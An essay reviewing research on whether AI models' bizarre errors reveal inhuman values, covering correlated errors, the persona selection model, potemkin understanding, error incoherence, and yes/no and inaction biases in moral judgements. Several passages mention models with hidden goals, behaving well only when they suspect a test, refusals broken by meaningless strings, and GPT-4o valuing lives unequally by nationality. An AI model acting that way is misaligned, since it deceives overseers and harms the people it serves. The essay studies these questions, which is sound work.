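GPT-4o is an old model known to handle rotated images poorly, so newer models may well not share this particular failure. But tests on upright faces alone would have given good evidence that the model's errors were human-like, and little evidence about how it handled an unfamiliar version of the same task. Human-like errors in familiar cases are therefore limited reassurance about out-of-distribution cases, which are the ones that matter for generalization.

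### Do models converge on people or on each other?

Language models increasingly make the same mistakes as one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers from more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture chose the same wrong answer more often. So did more accurate models, even after accounting for company and architecture.

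Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different score. Their score extends error consistency by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probability a model gives to each option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model only with others in its group from different developers, and found that similarity rose with accuracy. This matters because developers increasingly use models to check other models, and a model is little help in catching mistakes it would make itself.

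Neither study compared the models' wrong answers with those of human test-takers, so we can't tell from them whether the models' errors are also becoming more like people's. Test writers make the wrong options on multiple-choice tests tempting, so strong models may be choosing the same ones as good students. Some shared answers may be marked wrong only because the official answer is wrong. Every model that knows the subject will give the same answer to such a question, and these questions make up a growing share of the apparent errors as models improve.

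When researchers have compared models with people and with each other, the models have usually been closer to each other than to people. This was true of the image networks in 2020 and of the ARC puzzles in 2026. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found the same pattern when it tested how well models predict which exam questions students find hard. Larger models were not reliably better, and the advanced ones converged on a ranking of difficulty that differed from the students'. Yet models seem to have some of the relevant information. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports that, across 60 models, internal activity tracks human ratings of difficulty, and more closely in larger models.

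Results are also mixed on whether larger models are more likely to fail where people do. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with 10,000 human solvers per puzzle on the New York Times Spelling Bee, in which players make words from a few letters. The correlation between human difficulty and the models' failures stayed between 0.28 and 0.30 across four sizes of Qwen model, so size alone didn't make their failures more human-like. The correlation was somewhat higher for better models, at 0.42 for Claude Haiku and 0.41 for GPT-5-mini.

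*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) found that, across 19 types of question, the types that people found harder tended to be easier for models, with a correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models struggled to count objects and to read text in pictures. The correlation is this strong partly because the question writers were trying to make models fail, but the results are still useful for seeing where the remaining differences lie.

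Whether premise 2 holds therefore depends on the domain. It is right about early image recognisers, which had an inhuman bias towards texture that their training pictures did not require. It is at most partly right about the best current vision models, depending on the task. On abstract puzzles, models choose the same kinds of mistaken rules as people but get stuck in different places. In everyday and causal reasoning, the evidence is mostly against premise 2, at least for reasoning about information in a prompt. The most capable models differ from us there largely by making fewer mistakes.

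Athreya and Malladi's results suggest that researchers can't draw conclusions about a model's honesty from its likeness to people on silhouettes. Their four tests all involved grouping or recognising things by sight, yet the models' rankings correlated only weakly from one test to another, at between 0.15 and 0.62. If likeness carries over this poorly from silhouettes to colours, a model's score on either is very weak evidence about how honest it will be, for example with a supplier's billing program.

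## What does a mistake reveal about what a system knows or wants?

A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" almost certainly knows the right form. Linguists and psychologists explain such slips by distinguishing competence (what a system can do in principle) from performance (what it does on a given occasion under given constraints). If a constraint causes a model's odd mistake, the mistake is weak evidence about what the model has learned and even weaker evidence about what it is trying to do.

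### Fair comparisons

Researchers who study infants and animals have long had to distinguish a lack of knowledge from a physical inability to show it. Babies drop their favourite toys, which could mean that they don't know things fall or just that they have poor control of their hands. To find out, psychologists showed them puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in the air. The babies looked longer at the floating ones, which suggests that they did expect objects to fall. Working around a physical limitation can also confirm a difference in what two species can learn. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to talk, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar.

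Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that comparisons between people and machines need the same care, and draws three rules from experiments on vision:

- Give the machine human limits. Elsayed and colleagues designed changes to a picture of a cat that would fool networks even through a model of the human retina. The changes added doglike features, and people who glimpsed the picture called it a dog too.
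- Give people the machine's limits. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from a network's own labels, people agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.
- Fit the task to each. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a picture until the patch shrinks past a certain size, and then they suddenly fail. Networks seemed to decline gradually, but the experimenters had selected the patches for people. When another team selected patches to suit the networks, the networks failed suddenly too.

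A difference that remains after such adjustments is probably one of competence. Firestone gives the example of Kim, Ricci and Serre, who trained nine convolutional networks on simple line drawings. The networks easily learned to tell whether one shape enclosed another, but stayed at or near chance at telling whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million. Both chose between the same two labels, and the drawings gave neither an advantage. Those networks are old, but the example shows that good evidence for premise 2 is an error that remains in a fair test, whether or not the error is bizarre.

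By this standard, miscounted letters are poor evidence of what a model knows or wants, because the model never received the letters. Giving the usual number of legs for a picture altered to add one is better evidence. The encoders had registered the extra leg, and the models could count well past five, but they gave the usual number even when they had time to reason.

That habit resembles what Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, call mechanistic interference, in which a network has a mechanism that solves the problem but another process disrupts it. They describe small networks trained on clock arithmetic. The networks had formed a general method, but answers they had memorised earlier interfered with their output until further training removed them.

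Millière and Rathkopf mainly object to a double standard. Psychologists accept that a student can pass an exam by cheating and that a knowledgeable student can fail from nerves. With language models, researchers readily suspect success without competence but almost never suspect failure despite competence. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching subjects with verbs in deeply nested sentences. Lampinen then noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. With a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

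They also object to treating any inhuman method as a lack of real competence. Claude's way of adding 36 and 59 is nothing like school arithmetic, but if it works on new sums, Claude is competent at addition. Similarly, a model might behave honestly through a process that no person uses, and this would matter only if the process made it behave differently from an honest person in a new case.

A comparison can also be unfair when it scores machines against an inflated picture of what people can do, which Buckner (2019) calls "anthropofabulation" in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. Most people are not at their best most of the time, and a human score based on majority votes hides their lapses.

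All this weakens the argument that odd errors reveal inhuman concepts, but it is less reassuring about how models behave. A supplier who receives a false "yes" is no better off if the model could in principle have answered truthfully. If something reliably interferes with a model's honesty in one kind of situation, the model is for practical purposes dishonest in that situation. Distinguishing competence from performance helps explain such a failure, and perhaps fix it, but does not make it harmless.

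### Right answers from the wrong rule

The gap can also run the other way. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three models 480 puzzles that resemble ARC's but are simpler, each built around one idea such as "inside" or "above". They asked the models to solve each puzzle and state the rule they used, then judged the rules by hand. In over 90% of the cases they checked, the model's answer followed from its stated rule, so the rules are a reasonable guide to how the models got their answers.

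OpenAI's o3 got about 76% of the puzzles right when it received the grids as numbers, compared with 73% for people, who saw pictures. But about 27% of o3's right answers used a rule that was wrong or that the designers hadn't intended, compared with about 7% of people's. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 listed the rarest colours, sorted them by their arbitrary number codes, and picked the colour with the second-smallest number, which happened to be the right one.

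When the models saw pictures instead, their scores underestimated how much they had understood. o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 24% and 6%.

The comparison with people is rough because people might also have used numerical shortcuts if they had received numbers, and because the team couldn't classify about 19% of the rules behind people's right answers. Still, the results illustrate premise 1 well. A right answer often doesn't show which rule produced it, and the models used an unintended rule more often than people did. A score on an honesty test doesn't show which rule produced the answers either.

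### An author who doesn't know when water boils

Three researchers at Anthropic offer the most direct reason to treat odd mistakes as separate from values. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) compare a language model to an author who is writing a character, the assistant that users talk to. They acknowledge that several people had proposed the idea before, but they name it and collect the evidence for it.

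According to the theory, a network learns to portray a huge range of personas in pre-training, and post-training then refines one of them, called the Assistant. The network learns these personas because it can't predict text about people without modelling what they believe and want. In one example, Linda asks David, a former colleague, for a reference, not knowing that he wants the same job. To continue the story plausibly, the network has to keep track of both characters' aims. In post-training, each training example acts as evidence about the Assistant's character. If developers reward a certain answer, the Assistant becomes more like a character who would give it.

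This explains some otherwise surprising results. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on text stating that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it replied in German, although no training example had shown Pangolin doing so. Marks and colleagues apply the same reasoning to emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow narrow training.

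They also point to behaviour that nobody would have trained on purpose. Claude Sonnet 4.5, explaining why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending business promised to deliver a customer's order in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a thought about its secret goal, it completed the thought by naming the goal as making paperclips, the stock example in stories about AI takeover.

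Evidence from inside the networks supports the same conclusion. Activity patterns that represent sarcasm or flattery in ordinary human text also make the Assistant sarcastic or flattering when researchers activate them. Lu and colleagues found a direction in the network's activity that tracks how Assistant-like its current character is. The same direction exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

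Odd mistakes look like a problem for this theory, since a human-like character should know that 9.9 is larger than 9.11. Marks and colleagues answer with an analogy. Suppose a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C. There are three ways to read the mistake:

- The author knows better and wants the character to be wrong.
- The author wants the character to be right but can't manage it, perhaps because the author also believes that water boils at 50°C.
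- The words serve some purpose other than portraying the character. The author might be sending readers a coded message in the digits.

Only the coded message would count against the theory, because in that case the author has stopped trying to portray a character. Marks and colleagues think typical bizarre mistakes have one of the other two explanations. A model that miscounts the r's in "strawberry" probably does so because the underlying network doesn't know how many there are. The theory therefore predicts "human-like intentions", carried out only as well as the network's abilities allow.

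They apply the same reasoning to a harder case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, reasoned correctly that it does, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Their best guess is that the network represented the Assistant in two conflicting ways, as a character who answers "no" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions and as one who is knowledgeable and helpful. An actor given contradictory stage directions might be similarly unconvincing. They also think that meaningless strings of text can break a model's refusals because of faults in the network, which spoil its portrayal of the Assistant without changing the character.

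If the theory is right, premise 3 fails for most of the errors that people find unsettling. The miscounting would come from the author's limited skill, while the values would come from the character. An author who is bad at arithmetic can still write a convincing honest bookkeeper.

### What would refute the theory?

Attributing odd mistakes to the network's limited abilities is a convenient reply, because almost any mistake can be explained that way. A critic could fairly ask what kind of mistake would count against the theory.

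If a model's errors served a hidden purpose, they should depend on what was at stake. The model would miscount only when a wrong count was useful. This pattern hasn't shown up in errors about fingers. Models also wrongly give the usual number of legs for a puma when nobody gains anything from the answer, which looks much more like limited ability than a hidden purpose.

This protects the theory but does little to support it. A network with no persona, or with thoroughly alien aims, would presumably also give pumas four legs. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the error is weak evidence either for or against the theory.

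"Limited ability" is also less precise than it seems. The vision encoders had registered the puma's extra leg, so the system in some sense had the information and still wrote the wrong number. Simple ignorance therefore doesn't explain the error, though explaining it doesn't require a hidden purpose.

Strange conduct is a better test of the theory than strange arithmetic errors, because the theory's predictions about misconduct are easier to prove wrong. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to have causes that people would recognise, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, and to involve the same internal patterns as similar behaviour in human text. Persistent misconduct that fitted no character in human writing would be strong evidence against the theory.

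However, pre-training text gives a model a very wide range of characters to draw on, including chatbots, video game characters and murderous computers as well as people. The secret wish to make paperclips came from the non-human characters. So although the theory makes some kinds of strangeness less likely, a model could fit it perfectly and still extend its values in a way that no ordinary person would, by portraying somebody's idea of an inhuman machine.

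### Agency outside the character

The reassurance also depends on how much of a model's behaviour comes from the character. Marks and colleagues leave this open and describe a range of views. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a program and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is a "shoggoth", a monster from horror fiction that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. In between, the network might have a simple routing mechanism that selects which persona to portray.

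Their example of a router involves honesty. Suppose a network can portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to portray an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's denial would be sincere, so someone who examined only the characters' values would find nothing wrong, even though the user would be deceived.

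One experiment suggests that preferences like the Assistant's affect what a model writes even when it isn't writing as the Assistant. The researchers wrote a user's message that promised a task Claude likes if a coin came up heads and a harmful task if it came up tails. They cut the message off just before the result and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue it as the user. In one version, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions, it consistently favoured the outcome that Claude would prefer, while the same network before post-training was typically close to even. This may mean that the network has acquired preferences of its own, or only that the Assistant's traits affect everything it writes. Marks and colleagues don't think the experiment shows which explanation is right.

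Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect the character to account for most of what a model does. Post-training seems mostly to draw out abilities the network already has, and reusing an existing persona is an easier way to fit the training examples than building a new agent from scratch. But they acknowledge that much larger amounts of post-training could weaken the first reason. Game-playing programs that learn only by playing against themselves show that a network can become very good at pursuing a goal without any personas to draw on. The theory is therefore less reassuring for models whose training is more like that of these programs. Marks and colleagues write that their theory did not seem to become a worse guide to model behavior during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but this is an impression, not a measurement.

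### Passing a test made for people

Even if odd errors reveal nothing bad about a model's values, they may make good behaviour less reassuring. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why formally.

An exam covers a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a subject, but it works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question will expose the mistake.

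Let an interpretation of a concept be a function f that marks every relevant piece of text as a valid or invalid use of it. Let f* be the correct interpretation, and let H be the set of all interpretations that people have, right or wrong. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S for which

if f is in H, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

Only people who understand a concept answer all of its keystone questions correctly. This guarantee covers only the ways people interpret the concept, so a model that interprets it differently can answer every keystone question correctly and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. A test made for people is sure to work on models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

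In the paper's main example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to write in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme, but it correctly said they didn't rhyme when asked to check. It is hard to think of a misunderstanding of rhyme that would lead a person to give all three answers.

To measure how common this is, the team tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. After a correct definition, they still misclassified just over a quarter of examples, where guessing would get half wrong, and they failed about 40% of the time when asked to write or edit an example. Requiring several correct classifications as well as a definition improved the test only modestly.

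The team also asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, and later to judge whether what they had produced was an example. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time on average, but the rate was about 32% for GPT-4o and less than 2% for o3-mini.

A significant gap in the study is that no people took the same tests. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of failures that a person who understood the concept would not make, but they have no human failure rate to compare with the 40%. Some of the tests were hard. In one, models had to spot psychological biases in online forum posts, with behavioural scientists supplying the right answers. Many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would probably miss it there. So the rates measure how far models fall short of ideal understanding, and only part of that shortfall is inhuman.

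The formal argument holds whatever the rates are, and it also applies to tests of values. Suppose an examiner tests a bookkeeper's honesty with questions about customers, colleagues and the tax office. Almost no person who passed would feel free to lie to a billing program, because people don't learn the rule "be honest unless the listener is software". A model might learn that rule, and it would still pass the test.

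Suppose, using invented numbers, that an examiner is 50% confident that a candidate's honesty will carry over to new situations. A candidate whose honesty would carry over has a 95% chance of passing. Among people, a candidate whose honesty wouldn't carry over has a 10% chance, so a pass raises the examiner's confidence to about 90%. Among models, if unusual rules let half of the candidates whose honesty wouldn't carry over pass, a pass raises it only to about 66%, which is still higher than before the test. This illustrates Krueger's point about the bar exam, which concerns assurance. Inhuman errors can reduce the value of a good result without being evidence of bad values.

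The argument applies only partly to values. Defining a concept such as rhyme correctly is a fair test of whether a person understands it, but a con artist can define honesty without being honest. People judge each other's values mainly by conduct over time, often when something is at stake. A gap between explaining a value and acting on it is therefore less peculiar to machines than the same gap for a concept like rhyme. It would be peculiar to machines to behave well only up to a boundary no person would draw, but a study of rhymes and game theory can't show how often that happens.

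### Consistent errors and random ones

A mistake that a model makes every time is different evidence from one that it makes now and then. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the difference by asking models the same questions at least 30 times and splitting the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The paper's main measure, error incoherence, is variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if its mistakes are pure scatter.

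Consider two models that take a test of ten yes-or-no questions many times and average 70%. Model A always fails the same three questions. Model B fails each of the ten questions on 30% of its attempts. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the averages per question are:

| | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
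| Model B | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Model B's average answer is 0.7, which is 0.3 short of 1, so its squared bias is 0.09. Its variance is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. The two models have the same score, but only Model A's mistakes suggest that it has learned something specific and wrong.

The study covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on programming tasks and on questions about science, general knowledge and safety. The clearest result was that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Even among repeated attempts at the same question, the longer attempts had more scattered errors, though they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

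Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the result for the hardest questions was noisy. The team also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at reaching it reliably. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as theory predicts, but it can't correct an action an agent has already taken, such as sending a payment.

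Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In their summary for Anthropic's alignment blog, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

The blogger RobertM objected to the study in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, pointing out that error incoherence measures what share of a model's error is scattered, not how much error there is. A model that almost never fails can therefore score very high if its few failures are scattered, even though nobody would ordinarily call it incoherent. RobertM also argued that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability, not a tendency to pursue the wrong thing. The study's team agreed in a reply that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion, and revised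 the wording.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the result about longer reasoning. A long argument can plausibly end at more of the answer options than a short one can, so the scatter might come from the questions and reveal little about the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure lumps together at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

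The objection that matters most for values is RobertM's complaint that the study assumes models don't hide their aims. Sohl-Dickstein, the study's senior author, replied that a model with hidden aims would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, which would show up as bias. That is true once the model acts on its aims, but a model that behaves perfectly whenever it suspects it is being tested makes no errors there to split into bias and variance. The study also used tasks with clear right answers, for which the team believed training had rewarded roughly the right thing. The team expects bias to dominate in capable models when developers reward the wrong thing, and developers risk doing that when they reward answers people approve of as a stand-in for honest ones.

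The distinction between scattered and consistent errors is still useful for interpreting individual mistakes. Scattered errors are poor evidence of any goal, because a goal should push behaviour in one direction. Consistent errors may reveal a goal, but they could equally reflect a habit or a false belief. Finger-counting errors are quite consistent from one session to the next, but probably only because hands usually have five fingers.

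We can tell a goal from a habit by changing the situation so that they lead to different answers. The supplier in the invoice example delivered ten crates and billed for nine, so a false "yes" saves the firm money. Suppose the supplier next delivers ten crates and bills for eleven. A model that confirms both bills is probably giving the usual answer, even when it costs the firm money. A model that confirms the bill for nine and disputes the bill for eleven is acting as if it wants to keep costs down and will let a false statement stand to do so. If it confirms each bill on some attempts and disputes it on others, it may have no stable rule. A few dozen answers to both bills could distinguish these cases, which a single false "yes" can't do.

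### When ability and conduct come apart in people

In people too, weak abilities and good values often go together, and even a brilliant accountant may embezzle. Someone who can't read a map may be scrupulously honest, and we wouldn't usually take their poor map reading as a reason to distrust them with money. People may be tempted to judge an AI system that miscounts fingers the same way.

We don't worry that a bad map reader is dishonest, because people have known many bad map readers and have never noticed that they steal more than others do. We have no comparable record for models, which have existed for only a few years and change every few months. Popular models also share much of their training data and many of their methods, so a hundred of them would provide less independent evidence than a hundred people.

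We also judge the map reader's honesty against a background we share with them, including a childhood among other people and a fear of being caught. That background would keep them honest even if their sense of direction were much worse. In a model, the same network and training process produce both the counting and the honesty. The two may still be largely separate inside the network, as the persona selection model implies, but we can't establish this from the human cases.

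## Do models' moral judgements go wrong in the ways people's do?

A model's moral judgements are more direct evidence about its values than its miscounting fingers, because judging whether an act is wrong requires values. But they show only what the model says when asked, not what it would do.

In 2023, Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with people's ratings from psychological studies. The acts ranged from yelling at a server to harming another person. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.95, and the correlation held across ages and genders. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues suspected that the correlation was so high because the scenarios resembled text the model had seen many times in training.

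### One changed letter

Schröder and colleagues took 30 of the scenarios and wrote a second version of each, keeping nearly all the words but changing the meaning. They had 374 people in the United States rate either the originals or the new versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). They gave four models the same instructions, along with examples of rated scenarios. One of the models, Centaur, is Llama 3.1 70B further trained on about 10 million human answers from psychology experiments.

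| Rater | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

In one original scenario, somebody cuts off a local elder's beard to shame him. The new version changes one letter, turning "shame" into "shave". People's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's barely moved, from −3.90 to −3.82. A model that condemns humiliating an old man and a model that condemns any sentence about cutting off an elder's beard would both agree with people on the original scenario, so only the new version can distinguish them.

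People's average rating switched between approval and disapproval on eight of the 30 scenarios, while GPT-4o-mini's never did. The model condemned running on the course to win a marathon as strongly as taking a shortcut to win it. It also gave nearly identical approval ratings to campaigns to release rightfully and wrongfully convicted prisoners.

A correlation of 0.99 is also easier to reach than it sounds. People rated all 30 original acts as clearly good or clearly bad, with no average rating between −1.9 and 2.4. A rater who gave +1 to all the good acts and −1 to all the bad ones would correlate with people at about 0.99. High agreement on these originals shows that a model can tell familiar good acts from familiar bad ones, but it is very little evidence of how the model handles finer distinctions.

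The models' mistakes look more like misreadings than signs of strange values. It is hard to think of any value, human or alien, that condemns running in a marathon to win. The models more likely responded to a familiar sentence instead of the one they were given, much as they say that a five-legged puma has four legs. People may occasionally do this too. They gave an average rating of 1.76 to somebody who helped a man in a wheelchair "into" a busy intersection, probably because some of them read it as "across".

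*Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila, 2024) reports similar failures of recognition. The chatbots tested gave good answers to questions that mentioned dignity, but mostly missed threats to human values that were only implicit in a scenario.

All these models are old, and newer ones may well respond to the changed letter. The gap was also smaller for the two Llama models. After the researchers corrected for running many tests, these models' ratings of the original and new versions were not significantly more alike than people's. But Centaur did hardly better than ordinary Llama, so training on millions of human answers helped little with these scenarios.

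### An enlarged human bias and one that people lack

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans on 22 problems. In nine of them, self-interest conflicted with the good of a group, such as when deciding whether to save water in a drought. The models were more altruistic than the people on these problems. The other 13 were moral dilemmas about subjects such as assisted suicide and whistle-blowing. The models usually favoured doing nothing in these dilemmas, whether or not acting would break a moral rule, and they did so more than people did.

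Psychologists call this preference omission bias. People have it too, but the models showed the same bias more strongly. Some of the difference might be defensible, since an assistant that knows little about a stranger's situation has reason to hesitate before recommending something drastic.

A second experiment, with 474 people, found a bias that is harder to defend. Most of the models leaned towards answering "no", so their advice reversed when the question was put the opposite way. A model with this bias might answer "no" when a user asks whether to report a colleague, and "no" again when the user asks whether to keep quiet. The wording affected people somewhat, but they didn't lean towards "no". A third experiment, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum, found the same pattern.

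Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, a habit called acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for the same habit in models and instead found a bias towards answering "no", whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement.

This inhuman pattern probably comes from post-training, which is meant to make the model a good assistant, and not from learning to predict human text. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a final experiment in which Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot had both biases, while the pre-trained version and Centaur had neither. Maier told Dolan that asking people to rate a model's answers isn't enough to catch such biases. One likely reason is that a person who sees one sensible "no" can't tell that the model would also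 say "no" to the opposite question.

### Yes and no in newer models

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 20 moral dilemmas, with 1.35 million questions in all. The method separates a model's view of a dilemma from the effect of the answer format. Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses a certain course of action when "yes" is the answer that endorses it, and p₋ the probability when "no" is. Then

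z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and b = p₊ − p₋,

where z estimates the model's leaning towards that course and b measures the pull of the format. If a model endorses the course 30% of the time when that takes a "yes" and 90% of the time when it takes a "no", z is 0.2 and b is −0.6. It mildly favours the course but is strongly drawn to "no".

A pull of this kind can come from the word itself, its position among the printed options, or a preference for affirming or rejecting whatever the question proposes. Huang varied these separately. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, b was −0.91, the largest of any model. The word accounted for −0.70 of this and the position for −0.21. The model had almost no preference for rejecting proposals as such.

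GPT-5.6 Luna looked nearly unbiased, with a b of −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and balanced their order, the model showed a bias of +0.42 towards affirming the proposal. This is closer to human acquiescence than the older models' bias towards "no" is, although Huang did not test people.

These pulls could easily mislead somebody who tests a model for honesty. If a supplier delivers ten crates but bills for nine, the honest answer to "Is this invoice correct?" is "no". A model drawn to "no" would pass that test by luck, then falsely answer "no" if another program sent it the question "Does this invoice contain an error?" Asking both questions would expose the problem, which a tester could miss by asking only one.

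The format mattered most in dilemmas where the model was close to undecided, and hardly at all where it strongly favoured one option. When Huang let models answer in their own words, they reached a decision about 97.5% of the time. A second model classified those decisions, and the classifications correlated at about 0.87 with the models' separate ratings of each option. So most of these models seem to have a fairly stable judgement of each dilemma that a yes-or-no question distorts. The flips are poor evidence of strange values, but they would still do harm if a model had to give another program a one-word answer.

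### Does reasoning close the gaps?

Reasoning narrows these gaps but doesn't reliably close them. In Huang's tests, reasoning moved Sonnet 4.5's pull 0.70 closer to zero, and Luna's preference for affirming fell from 0.42 to 0.22 as the requested effort rose. With maximum reasoning, every pull was small for Claude Opus 5, but Sonnet 4.6 still favored a particular word. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 did no reasoning on 96.5% of questions, so a reasoning model may still answer like a non-reasoning one.

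Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the preference for inaction in *OMIT the Action*, using 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies injured and in pain. In the first version, a friend will kill it humanely if the driver asks, and in the second, the friend will do so unless the driver objects. A driver who thinks the deer should die should say "yes" to asking the friend and "no" to stopping the friend. Saying "no" both times leaves the deer alive in the first version and dead in the second.

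Eight models, mostly older ones, chose inaction in both versions of a scenario 30% of the time on average. Asking them to reason step by step cut this to 14%, but the opposite inconsistency, acting in both versions, rose from 6% to 14%. Consistent answers rose from 64% to 72%. Asking the models to imagine the reverse version before answering raised the rate of double inaction to 57%. Among newer models tested without these instructions, the rate of double inaction was 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12% for Grok 4.3.

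These rates probably overstate the preference for inaction. In every scenario, doing nothing meant answering "no", so a model biased towards that word would get the same score as one reluctant to act. This may well have raised Sonnet 4.5's rate, since it strongly favoured "no" in Huang's tests. Lee and colleagues also chose scenarios on which moral theories disagree. On a random sample of all their scenarios, the average rate for the eight models was about 17%.

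Newer models that reason at length are therefore more consistent than the models Cheung and colleagues tested, but it is unclear how they compare with people. Lee and colleagues tested no human participants, and neither their study nor Huang's repeated the test in which a small change of wording reverses the moral meaning.

### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

So far, the odd judgements look mostly like misreadings or effects of format. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that models also have values of their own, and that some of these are disturbing. They made 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the team asked each question with the options in both orders. They then looked for a set of scores that would explain the choices. Each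 outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ turns the scaled difference into a probability. If the scores predict choices that the team left out when fitting them, the preferences are coherent. They became more coherent as models grew. The largest models had circular preferences, such as favouring A over B, B over C and C over A, less than 1% of the time.

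To compare lives, the team fitted a curve for each country, U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the number of lives saved. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life, and its own wellbeing was worth more than that of a middle-class American. If these results are right, they show that the model's values differ from people's, not that it mispredicted what people think, since nobody asked it to predict anyone's opinion.

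The ten-to-one figure needs some care, however. If two countries' curves have the same slope a, the number of lives in country 1 that equals one life in country 2 is

n = exp((b₂ − b₁) / a).

If the gap between b₂ and b₁ is 0.23, a slope of 1 gives an exchange rate of about 1.3 lives to one, and a slope of 0.1 gives about ten to one. The same slight preference between countries can therefore look trivial or appalling, depending on how much the number of lives affects the model's preferences. People are also known to be insensitive to large numbers of victims, so a similar calculation might produce some disturbing exchange rates for them.

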